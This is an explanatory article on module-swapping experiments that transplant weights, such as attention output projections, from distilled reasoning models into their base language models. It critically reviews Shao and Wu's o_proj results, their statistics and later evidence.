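# Module-swapping experiments between base and reasoning language models

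## How a module swap works

In a module-swapping experiment, researchers copy some of the weights (the numbers stored in a neural network) from one network into another and measure what the resulting network can do. Researchers who study reasoning run these experiments on pairs of large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each pair consists of a base model and a reasoning model, which its developers made by training the base model further until it wrote out long reasoning before answering. The extra training changed the weights but not the design of the network, so if the reasoning model solves problems that the base model cannot, the cause must lie in the differences between their weights. To try to find which weights are responsible, researchers copy some of the reasoning model's weights into the base model, leave the rest unchanged, and test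 whether the base model gains the ability.

The model that supplies the copied weights is the donor, the model that receives them is the recipient, and the product is a hybrid. A module is any named set of weights that the experimenter chooses to move together. Nobody trains the hybrid afterward, so anything it can do that the recipient could not must result from the swap.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) moved only the attention output projection matrices from a reasoning model into a small base model. The hybrid solved competition problems that the base model had failed to solve. Shao and Wu proposed that these matrices are mainly responsible for reasoning and that the other modules serve conversation. Experiments from 2026 point instead to the feed-forward blocks, to regions of layers, or to changes that work only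 together. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the modules are, where the model pairs come from, and what a hybrid can prove in principle.

### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of layers with the same design and different weights. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It begins at the bottom of the stack as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and at the top an output head converts it into a score for each possible next token. In between, each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, usually abbreviated MLP. Each block reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer $l$ as

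$$Z'_l = Z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z_{l-1}))$$

$$Z_l = Z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(Z'_l))$$

where $Z_l$ stacks the residual vectors of all positions after layer $l$. The plus signs matter for what follows. No block replaces the stream; each only adds to it, and every later block reads the sum. Because all the blocks write into one common space, it at least makes sense to take a block out of one model and ask how it behaves among the blocks of another.

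The normalization step, written Norm, keeps the numbers in a workable range. In the models discussed below it divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the normalization gain. Inside the blocks, in the simplified form that Shao and Wu use, the computation is

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = W_o\left[\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_q x)(W_k x)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(W_v x)\right]$$

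$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x)\right]$$

Attention is the only part of the layer that lets one position use information from another. The query projection $W_q$ and the key projection $W_k$ turn each position's vector into a query and a key, and the match between the current query and each earlier key determines how much attention that earlier position gets. The softmax turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and $d$ is the length of a query. The value projection $W_v$ determines the information taken from each attended position. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices, and the output projection $W_o$ combines their results into the vector that attention adds to the stream.

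The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Its gate and up projections each map the position's vector to a much wider one. The block applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the gate output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up output. The down projection then maps the product back to the width of the stream.

The standard view among interpretability researchers, which *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) calls established, is that feed-forward blocks store factual associations and attention heads move information between positions. This view gives no clear prediction about reasoning. Writing a long solution requires carrying intermediate results from one line to the next, which seems to be work for attention, but it also requires mathematical knowledge, which feed-forward blocks would store.

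The modules differ greatly in size, as in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists 28 layers for this size of model, each with 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads. A configuration file from a derivative of the model on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, lists a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, a feed-forward width of 8,960 and a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. Multiplying these dimensions gives the weight counts.

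| Module | Weights, all layers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 88 million | 5.7% |
| Output projection | 66 million | 4.3% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 1,156 million | 74.9% |
| Token embeddings | 233 million | 15.1% |
| Biases and normalization gains | 0.14 million | under 0.01% |

Swapping the feed-forward blocks transfers more than seventeen times as many weights as swapping the output projection. When one of the two hybrids works and the other collapses, the cause may be the number of weights swapped, the modules' different functions, or both.

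### Where the pairs come from

Developers make reasoning models in two main ways, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used both. Reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers a program can check. For each question the model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs, and simple rules reward a correct result and the required format. Each answer's reward $r_i$ then becomes an advantage relative to its group of $G$ answers,

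$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the training step makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less so, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. Nothing in the reward prescribes a way of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained in this way from a model called DeepSeek-V3-Base, nevertheless went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition whose two papers give 30 problems a year, and its answers grew steadily longer as it improved.

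In distillation, which takes less compute, a strong reasoning model writes out solutions and a smaller model trains to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six openly available models on them, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are the donors in much of the swapping literature, and they and their bases are the running example below. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists the distilled 1.5B model at 28.9% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, and the distilled 7B model at 55.5% and 92.8%. Current models are far stronger, but these two are useful here because anyone can download both them and their bases.

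One drawback of these donors is that they were trained on ordinary dialogue as well as reasoning. Of the 804,745 training samples that *DeepSeek-R1* counts, 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code, but 177,812 are general material such as creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions. Qwen's model card, which the software library PaddleNLP reproduces, describes the recipient, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as a base model for completing text and a starting point for fine-tuning, and lists a separate version for chatting. The weight difference within this pair, the donor's weights minus the recipient's, therefore reflects both kinds of training. A swap meant to isolate reasoning has to separate it from conversational skills learned in the same training run. The donors also learned by imitation, so results from them may not apply to a model that acquired its reasoning through reinforcement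 learning.

The two models in a swap must have the same architecture, because a matrix can only replace another of the same shape. Their hidden units and residual stream coordinates must also correspond. The order of the hidden units in a feed-forward block is arbitrary, since permuting the rows of the gate and up projections and the columns of the down projection in the same way leaves the block's output unchanged. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in a similar sense. Two networks trained from different random weights therefore end up with different orderings, and a matrix moved from one to the other would read from and write to the wrong coordinates. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts from the base model's ordering and usually changes the weights only modestly.

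The recipient must also be the model the donor was trained from. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B have the same shapes, so software would accept either as the recipient for the 7B donor, but the difference between the donor's weights and those of Qwen2.5-7B would include the Qwen team's mathematics training. Some secondary sources get the ancestry wrong. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) treats the 7B donor as a descendant of plain Qwen2.5-7B, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* gives a mathematics model as the base of the 14B version. DeepSeek's own model card names Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the 7B model and plain Qwen2.5-14B for the 14B. A "base" may also have had instruction tuning already, as with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the same card gives as the base of the 70B distilled model. Shao and Wu use only pairs with a published base and a documented training procedure, which rules out several well-known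 reasoning models.

### Building and testing a hybrid

After choosing a pair of models, the experimenter chooses the set of modules to move, $S$. This can be one type of matrix in every layer, all the attention blocks, or everything in a range of layers. Sun and colleagues move units as small as a single attention head or feed-forward neuron. To move a whole neuron, they copy its columns of the gate and up projections and its row of the down projection. For a head, they copy only the query and output slices, because in many recent models several heads share one set of keys and values (six query heads per set in the 1.5B model), and copying the shared part would change the other heads that use it.

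The copying itself is trivial. Write $\theta_D$ for the donor's weights and $\theta_R$ for the recipient's. For each tensor $X$ (a matrix or vector of weights), the hybrid has

$$\theta_H[X] = \begin{cases}\theta_D[X] & \text{if } X \in S\\ \theta_R[X] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

or, with a mask $m_S$ that is 1 on the weights in $S$ and 0 elsewhere,

$$\theta_H = \theta_R + m_S \odot (\theta_D - \theta_R)$$

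Two related operations have formulas similar to that of a full swap but differ from it in what they can show. Interpolation multiplies the weight difference by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so each affected weight lies between those of the parents. The other operation adds a scaled weight difference, $\theta_T + \lambda(\theta_D - \theta_R)$, where $\lambda$ may exceed 1 or be negative and the target $\theta_T$ may be a third model. Both are useful for building models, but a full swap only recombines tensors that training produced, and it has no scaling factor for the experimenter to adjust until the result looks good.

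A module swap must also account for small tensors such as bias vectors. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) explains that Qwen models omit biases from most layers but include them in the query, key and value projections, and Qwen2.5 keeps them there. Swapping an output projection therefore means moving only a weight matrix, whereas a query projection also has a bias vector that the experimenter must move or leave behind. Leaving it behind combines one model's weights with the other's bias, which produces queries that neither model would have computed from the same input.

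A less obvious choice is whether to swap the normalization gains along with the projections. A gain $g$ scales the normalized vector just before a projection $W$, so their combined effect is $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$. Combining the donor's $W$ with the recipient's $g$ gives a product that matches neither parent model's. Shao and Wu suspected that mismatched gains were the reason their swap stopped helping at 7B.

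The experimenter must also decide how to handle embeddings, which are structured differently in the two 1.5B models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists the 1.5B size with tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix serves as both the input embedding and the output head; the 7B size has two separate matrices. DeepSeek's model card says the company slightly changed the configurations of its distilled models, and one of the changes was to untie the embeddings. Hugging Face's *MiniMath-R1-1.5B / config.json*, a file that a later model inherited from the 1.5B donor, turns tying off. The donor thus has a separate output head, which the recipient lacks. Copying only the donor's input embedding into a tied recipient also changes the recipient's output head. The configuration files also set different maximum text lengths, 4,096 tokens for the base model and 131,072 for the donor. Serving software that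 enforces the shorter limit could cut a hybrid off in the middle of a long solution.

A quick check catches many such mistakes. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) exchanges attention patterns between checkpoints without changing their weights. A checkpoint given its own patterns reproduces its original output scores to four decimal places. The equivalent check for weights is to copy every tensor from the donor, including any leftover tensors, and confirm that the resulting model's outputs match the donor's exactly.

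The next step is to generate text with the hybrid. Base models and reasoning models expect different prompts, and it is not obvious which kind a hybrid should get. Shao and Wu found that their models often gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies through a chat interface but coherent ones in plain text generation, and they suspected that the models misinterpreted the system prompt. A hybrid can therefore look broken when the problem is the prompt format. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, tested a 7B hybrid with and without worked examples in the prompt, which are usually added to help base models. The examples cut its average accuracy from 29.4% to 14.7%.

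Scores on small tests can be misleading. One problem on a year's AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, and these models sample their answers at random, so a second run can give a different score. Hu and colleagues let each model write up to 32,768 tokens and had it answer every AIME problem ten times. They also measured response length, because a hybrid might reason at greater length without becoming more accurate. Repetitive loops can inflate length, so they scanned each response in 200-token windows and cut it off where a single repeated phrase filled more than a quarter of a window. Averaged over four benchmarks, this filter truncated 31.6% of their hybrid's responses and 0.2% of the donor's.

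### Sufficiency, necessity and the complement

If the hybrid reasons well, the modules in $S$ are sufficient to produce that ability when combined with the rest of the base model. Sun and colleagues describe their weight transplants as a sufficiency test in this sense. To test necessity, one starts from the reasoning model, returns some modules to their earlier weights, and checks whether reasoning gets worse.

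The two tests sound like separate experiments, and papers often present them that way, but every swap is both at once. Let $A$ be the base model and $B$ the reasoning model, and let $S^c$ stand for everything outside $S$. Copy $S$ from $B$ into $A$, and the result has $B$'s weights in $S$ and $A$'s weights in $S^c$. Now start from $B$ and copy $S^c$ into it from $A$. The result again has $B$'s weights in $S$ and $A$'s weights in $S^c$. It is the same model, number for number:

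$$H(A \leftarrow B;\, S) = H(B \leftarrow A;\, S^c)$$

A single hybrid therefore tests both whether $S$ is sufficient for reasoning and whether the changes in the rest of the network are necessary. If the hybrid reasons, $S$ is enough without those changes. If it fails, at least one of them is needed.

Hu and colleagues took the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and replaced all its feed-forward weights with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is the same as giving the base model the reasoning model's attention blocks, embeddings, gains and output head. The hybrid showed little sign of reasoning, and its answers averaged about 1,200 tokens. The result means that adding the changes outside the feed-forward blocks to the base model is not sufficient for reasoning, and that the feed-forward changes are necessary in the reasoning model. It doesn't show whether the feed-forward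 changes would suffice alone. Testing that requires the opposite hybrid, which combines the reasoning model's feed-forward weights with the rest of the base model.

Any division of the network into two parts gives two possible hybrids, and testing both is much more informative than testing only one.

| Base model plus the donor's $S$ | Base model plus the donor's $S^c$ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
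| reasons | fails | $S$ is sufficient and necessary |
| fails | reasons | $S$ is neither sufficient nor necessary |
| reasons | reasons | each part is sufficient, so neither is necessary |
| fails | fails | both parts are necessary, and neither is sufficient |

The claim that reasoning is located in one module requires the result in the top row. If an experimenter builds only the left-hand hybrid and it succeeds, the result fits both the top row and the third row, where swapping in the other half of the network would have transferred the ability just as well.

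Real hybrids seldom sort themselves so neatly into those that reason and those that fail. A common remedy is to express the score $s$ as a fraction of the gap between the parents,

$$\mathrm{recovery}(S) = \frac{s(H_S) - s(A)}{s(B) - s(A)}$$

where $H_S$ is the base model with the donor's $S$. Sun and colleagues normalize in the same manner, though they apply the fraction to an internal signal of instruction following and not to a test score. If the contributions of different modules simply added up, the recovery of $S$ and the recovery of $S^c$ would sum to one. A sum well below one means that the parts work together or that the operation did damage of its own, for transplanted weights may simply not fit their new surroundings. A sum above one means that the parts overlap.

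In these experiments, "necessary" refers only to one pair of models and the weights that one training run produced. A different run might have reached the same ability without changing those modules.

The identity also holds only when $S^c$ includes everything outside $S$, including any gains and embeddings not in $S$. Suppose one group copies the reasoning model's attention blocks into a base model and keeps the base model's gains and embeddings. Another group starts from the reasoning model, restores the base model's feed-forward blocks, and keeps the reasoning model's gains and embeddings. Both could fairly call the result a hybrid with donor attention and base feed-forward blocks, but the two models have different gains and embeddings and may behave differently.

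No one can try every division. Moving each of the seven types of projection matrix in all layers at once allows 128 combinations, and choosing which layers to move in a 28-layer model allows more than 268 million. Experimenters test a handful, and they generally pick $S$ because they already suspect it matters.

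## Swapping only the attention output projection

Shao and Wu chose the output projection (o_proj in model code) because reasoning training had changed its weights more than those of any other matrix in most of the model pairs they compared. To test whether this matrix alone could transfer reasoning ability, they built three hybrids, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the recipient and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the donor. One hybrid received only the donor's output projections, another only its query, key and value projections, and the third only its feed-forward blocks. Shao and Wu expected the hybrids to produce nonsense, or at best sentences unrelated to the task.

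### Four levels of output

Shao and Wu defined four levels of output to describe the results. Level I is nonsense, such as a row of opening brackets or the phrase "the importance of course" repeated endlessly. Level II is grammatical but off the subject. For example, a model asked for a short paragraph on the importance of reading books asks to be given some data. Level III fits the request but fails on difficult problems. At level IV the model reasons, usually correctly. Shao and Wu equate level III with conversation and level IV with reasoning. They argue that if a hybrid gives level IV answers to questions that the base model fails, the transplanted modules are likely to be critical for reasoning.

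The scale is somewhat inconsistent because its first three levels grade coherence and the fourth adds correctness. If it is applied to single answers, the base model reaches level IV whenever it solves a hard problem, which it did twice on the AIME. If it is applied to a whole benchmark, even the donor fails to meet the "in most cases" requirement, since it solved fewer than a quarter of the problems. Shao and Wu assign the top level to the o_proj hybrid only for "several questions". The levels are more useful for naming kinds of failure than for measuring ability.

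### Scores and sample answers

Shao and Wu tested the two parents and the three hybrids on AIME 2024. Multiplying each score by 30 gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 score | Problems solved, of 30 | Mean tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| o_proj hybrid | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value hybrid | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward hybrid | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
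| Reasoning model | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The o_proj hybrid solved six problems, compared with two for the base model and seven for the donor. Its recovery, the share of the gap between the base model and the donor that a hybrid closes, was therefore 80%. Its average answer length moved only 32% of the way from the base model's to the donor's. The hybrid with the donor's queries, keys and values wrote slightly shorter answers than the base model. The feed-forward hybrid wrote longer answers than the donor and solved no problems.

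In the sample answers, all three hybrids faced the same problem, about a woman named Aya who walks nine kilometers each morning and stops at a coffee shop. Given how long the outing takes at two different speeds, the solver must find how long it takes at a third. The o_proj hybrid reached the correct answer, 204 minutes, including 24 minutes at the coffee shop. The query, key and value hybrid began sensibly, then quoted a result of 12.0000000000000 as if it were a program's output, and answered 12. Shao and Wu rate its outputs at level III. The feed-forward hybrid repeated phrases such as "walking speeds increase", and they rate its outputs at level I. Aya's walk is the first problem of the first 2024 AIME paper, and AIME problems get harder as a paper goes on, so the example shows the o_proj hybrid solving one of the test's easier problems.

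Shao and Wu concluded from these results that the hybrid clearly reasons better than the base model and that o_proj is the key component. Their formal hypothesis is that in any language model that reasons well, the output projection is the most important module for reasoning, and perhaps the only one that matters.

### Testing the difference

The main comparison is between a model that solved two problems and one that solved six. If both models were equally likely to solve a problem, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.25 by Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established.

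| Comparison | Problems solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and o_proj hybrid | 2 and 6 | 0.25 |
| Base model and reasoning model | 2 and 7 | 0.15 |
| Base model and either other hybrid | 2 and 0 | 0.49 |
| o_proj hybrid and either other hybrid | 6 and 0 | 0.02 |
| o_proj hybrid and reasoning model | 6 and 7 | 1.00 |

One run of 30 problems is too small to test reliably whether a hybrid outperforms the base model. The base model answered two problems correctly, so a hybrid would have needed nine correct answers to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The reasoning model itself got fewer than nine, so this run does not reliably distinguish it from its base, although it is clearly better at mathematics.

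Fisher's test does not account for every model having faced the same problems. McNemar's test does, by counting only the problems that one model solved and the other did not. Shao and Wu do not list which problems each model solved, but the totals allow only three possibilities. The exact p-value is 0.125 if the hybrid kept both of the base model's successes and added four, 0.22 if it lost one and gained five, and 0.29 if it lost both and gained six. The difference is therefore not statistically significant even under the most favorable pairing.

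The best-supported difference in the table is between the o_proj hybrid and the other two. The number of weights moved cannot explain all of it, since the query, key and value projections together hold only about a third more weights than the output projections. The output projections may carry more of the reasoning ability, or they may simply be easier to replace without breaking the model. A swap that breaks the recipient hides whatever the transplanted weights might have contributed. Even if the feed-forward changes held most of what the donor learned, the feed-forward hybrid would still score zero, because it could not finish a sentence.

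Shao and Wu also did not report the opposite hybrid, a reasoning model with the base model's output projections. Without that result, even a perfectly reliable score of six would not show that o_proj is necessary in this pair of models.

### How much AIME scores vary

Fisher's test treats each problem as a random draw, so its result applies to AIME-like problems in general. A narrower question is whether the hybrid would beat the base model again on the same 30 problems. Scores vary less in that case, because a model tends to solve the easiest problems on nearly every attempt and the hardest on almost none. Other researchers have measured this run-to-run variation for both of Shao and Wu's parent models.

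Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. The seed determines the random choices a model makes when picking tokens. Changing only the seed moved AIME 2024 scores by as much as 15 percentage points, and they recommend averaging over at least ten seeds on tests this small. They did this for many models in a standardized comparison, where the base model averaged 11.3% (standard deviation between runs of 3.6 points) and the distilled model averaged 28.7% (standard deviation of 4.8 points).

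Shao and Wu's scores for both parents, 6.7% and 23.3%, are below these averages. All five of their scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is consistent with a single run per model. If the hybrid's score varies from run to run about as much as the donor's, the difference between one run of the hybrid and one run of the base model has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The observed difference, 13.3 points, is a little more than twice that. This is fair evidence that the swap helped on these particular problems, and stronger evidence than Fisher's test suggests.

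The hybrid's gain shrinks from 13.3 points to 8.7 when its 20.0% is compared with the base model's ten-seed average, and recovery falls from 80% to 50%. The hybrid's own score is also uncertain. Within two standard deviations of that score, recovery could be anywhere from none of the gap to all of it. Averaging ten runs of each model would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 6 points to about 2, which is enough to determine whether the hybrid beats its base on this test.

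Scores from different laboratories are only roughly comparable because they also depend on the test setup. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical experiments on five computing clusters, the AIME 2024 score of one 1.5B model varied by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, shifted results by up to 15 points across their models and tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues also limited the base model to 4,096 new tokens. Shao and Wu must have allowed longer answers, because their o_proj hybrid averaged 5,418 tokens. Hardware is unlikely to explain differences within Shao and Wu's own table, since they ran all their 1.5B models on the same kind of GPU.

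In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the donor, the distilled 1.5B model, 64 times on AIME 2024. It solved between 6 and 13 problems, with an average score of 31.2%. Two runs solved six problems, the same as the hybrid, and ten solved seven, the same as Shao and Wu's run of the donor. The hybrid's score is therefore at the bottom of the donor's range, and the two appear nearly tied only because Shao and Wu's run of the donor was one of its weaker ones. Sun, Lin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 93 runs to measure the donor's average to within one point at 90% confidence. They also found that scores can shift by up to 3.9 points between published versions of the AIME problems, which handle diagrams differently.

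AIME gains of this size have disappeared under repeated testing before. The Open-RS models, trained by reinforcement learning from the same distilled 1.5B model, were reported to gain 10 to 15% on AIME and two other competition benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them over repeated seeds and found no statistically significant improvement. The newer *ReasonBENCH* extends the concern beyond AIME. It runs repeated trials of ten reasoning strategies on six benchmarks and reports confidence intervals for both quality and cost, because single runs hide how much performance varies.

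A low score for the starting model can also exaggerate the apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized figures for the same models, and considered how the discrepancies might affect the papers' main claims. They point out that a model that has only learned to cope better with a test's format has not gained a new ability to reason. Shao and Wu's base model scored about four and a half points below its ten-seed average, so part of the apparent gain may come from a baseline score that was low by chance.

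MATH-500 would have been a better test of the hybrids. On its 500 problems, the two parents scored 51.7% and 84.9% in the standardized comparison, a gap of 33 points, so a hybrid that recovered even a third of that gap would stand out. Shao and Wu used MATH-500 to evaluate their fine-tuned models but give only AIME scores for the hybrids.

### Failure at 7B and above

The result did not hold for models of 7B and larger. Shao and Wu write that swapping the output projections in these models brought no notable improvement on complex mathematical problems, though it did not reduce accuracy and answers still grew longer. Swapping the query, key and value projections or the feed-forward blocks still did serious damage. They describe these hybrids in words and give no scores.

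Shao and Wu attribute the failure to the normalization gains. The donor's and recipient's gains differ substantially more in the larger pairs than at 1.5B, so a transplanted output projection would have to work with signals scaled differently from those in the donor. To test this, they copied the gains along with the output projections, but the resulting model still failed to reason effectively. They suggest that the rest of the base model was probably incompatible with the donor's gains.

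The original explanation implied that copying the gains would help, but it did not. The revised explanation, that the output projections need matching weights around them, may be right, but a skeptic who thinks that reasoning depends on changes throughout the network would say much the same. Whatever the cause, the larger hybrids fail the sufficiency test, because in those pairs the donor's output projections do not bring reasoning into the base model, with or without the gains.

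The 7B hybrid that Hu and colleagues built, described above, took only its feed-forward weights from the base model. It had the donor's output projections and gains, yet it hardly reasoned. If the larger hybrids fail to reason because some of their weights are incompatible with the gains, then at 7B the incompatible weights must include the feed-forward ones. A simpler explanation is that the donor's feed-forward blocks had learned something the hybrid needed.

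At 7B, the output projections lengthened answers without raising accuracy, so they evidently carried over some of the donor's writing style but little of its skill. This result also calls for caution about the 1.5B hybrid, whose longer answers looked like a sign that it was working through problems more carefully. Hochlehnert and colleagues found across six benchmarks that longer answers were more likely to be wrong, even among answers that ended well before the token limit.

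Shao and Wu kept their hypothesis and turned to training experiments that updated only selected modules of larger models. Those results are the main support for their claim at larger sizes. However, training lets the modules adapt to the rest of the network, so these experiments do not test whether a transplanted output projection works by itself.

### Prompting and stated limitations

Shao and Wu used plain generation and wrote their own evaluation code because the chat interface so often produced nonsense in the swapping experiments. They do not say which models did this. The choice of interface adds further uncertainty to a study that separates conversation from reasoning. Levels I and II are defined by nonsense and irrelevance, so the same hybrid could land on different levels depending on the interface. The evidence that the o_proj hybrid can converse also comes from text generated outside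 the format people normally use to converse with a model.

Plain generation may also have affected the parents' scores differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a question and found that leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, lowered scores, particularly for instruction-tuned models. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template. Omitting it could therefore have lowered the donor's score and made the hybrid look closer to the donor, although the donor's score of seven is also within the range that chance alone produces.

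Shao and Wu acknowledge that their findings come from a few model families and reasoning benchmarks and may not generalize to other architectures or tasks. They also acknowledge that some of the diagnostic results rest on qualitative judgments without statistical validation, and that they have no theory of what the output projection does in reasoning. They explain in an appendix that they do not focus on significance tests such as p-values. They offer the agreement among their different kinds of evidence as a practical alternative to error bars. That agreement can support a hypothesis, but it does not show whether the o_proj hybrid would solve six problems again if retested.

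### Later evidence

The paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2025. As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the o_proj swap, which is surprising because a replication would be inexpensive. Both parent models are free to download, and Shao and Wu ran their 1.5B models on a single A100 GPU. They promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, but the swap is simple enough to rebuild from the description.

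The closest later test is in *GRIP* (2026), which introduces a method for mixing two models' weights to get efficient reasoning. *GRIP* uses two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B: Thinking, which reasons at length, and Instruct, which answers more directly. The experiment gradually shifts one kind of block from the Instruct weights to the Thinking weights while keeping all other weights halfway between the two. When the attention blocks were shifted, including their output projections, average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed between 0.690 and 0.722, and answers became 26% longer. Shifting the feed-forward blocks raised accuracy from 0.612 to 0.782 and made answers 178% longer.

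If output projections dominated reasoning in this pair, moving the attention blocks should have had the larger effect, but it had a much smaller one. The experiment differs from Shao and Wu's in three ways, however. Both parents were already capable models, the surrounding weights were a blend of the two parents' weights, and the output projections were never moved separately from the queries, keys and values, which did harm when swapped in the 1.5B pair. *GRIP* therefore counts against the general hypothesis but does not settle what happened in the 1.5B hybrid.

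## Weight comparison, partial fine-tuning and deliberate damage

The o_proj swap worked only at 1.5B, so Shao and Wu's claim about language models in general depends on three other tests. They compared the weights of reasoning models with those of their bases, which gave them the idea of moving o_proj. They also trained selected modules while keeping the rest frozen, and this is their evidence for the claim in larger models. Finally, they damaged modules to see whether a model could still hold a conversation, which is their evidence that o_proj matters little for dialogue.

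### How far each module moved

For each type of matrix $X$ in each layer, Shao and Wu calculated the distance between the weights of the reasoning model $B$ and those of the base model $A$:

$$\lVert w_X(B)-w_X(A)\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(w_{X,i}(B)-w_{X,i}(A)\bigr)^2}$$

In the 1.5B pair, o_proj moved further than any other attention matrix and second furthest of all modules. In the 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B and 70B pairs, it moved furthest of all modules, and at 14B and 32B it moved at least twice as far as any other.

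This distance adds up the changes over all the weights in a matrix, so a larger matrix gets a larger value even if each weight changes by the same amount. Shao and Wu do not correct for this. At 32B, each feed-forward matrix has about 5.4 times as many weights as o_proj, so a correction would widen o_proj's lead over the feed-forward blocks. The typical change per weight was at least 4.6 times as large in o_proj as in those blocks. The key and value projections have only about a fifth as many weights as o_proj. That alone could make o_proj's distance 2.2 times as large as theirs, so individual weights in those two projections may have changed just as much as those in o_proj.

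Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value and plotted the distribution of these ratios. For every other type of matrix, the distribution had a single peak around zero, so most weights changed by a small fraction of their value. For o_proj, it had two peaks, and it is unclear why. Shao and Wu clipped the ratios to between −1 and 1. If the clipping moved ratios outside that range to the nearest limit, it would by itself create a peak at each end for a matrix with many large relative changes.

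All six pairs come from DeepSeek's distillation recipe, so their agreement does not show that o_proj also changes most in reasoning models trained in other ways. The recipe included general dialogue as well, so a natural control would be a model fine-tuned only on dialogue. If o_proj changed most there too, the pattern would have little to do with reasoning. Shao and Wu report no such control, and they allow that the large change could be a coincidence.

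### Why the size of a change does not show its function

Even a pattern specific to reasoning models would not show what o_proj does. If training changes a matrix by $\Delta W$, its output for an input $h$ changes by $\Delta W h$. A large $\Delta W$ has no effect on inputs that have no component in the directions it alters, and a small one can have a large effect on inputs that lie mostly along those directions. Later layers may then amplify or cancel the difference.

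Several experiments confirm that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) describes an early search for small sets of fine-tuned weights that account for a skill. Sets chosen by an optimization procedure performed much better than equally small sets of the weights that had moved furthest. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Training a random subset of the available weights moved them about as far as training a carefully selected subset did, but it hardly changed the model's predictions.

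*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its mathematical counterpart, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. It lists the 1% of channels (small groups of weights) that changed most between the two models, and the 1% identified from the models' internal activity as specific to an ability. For English mathematics, the lists overlapped by 4.66%, while two unrelated lists would overlap by 1% at most. The size of a change therefore gives some information about a channel's function, but it misses the great majority of the channels identified from activity.

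### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

The distilled donors learned by imitating another model's solutions, whereas reinforcement learning changes weights in a different pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any imitation. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given texts, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

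In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, the small set of weights that training changed was spread across the whole network. Nearly all matrices, whatever their type, had similar shares of changed weights, and only the normalization gains stayed almost fixed. The changes to a typical matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they could affect inputs in almost any direction. When the researchers repeated the training and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new models matched or beat the originals. One solved 72.2% of MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for its original.

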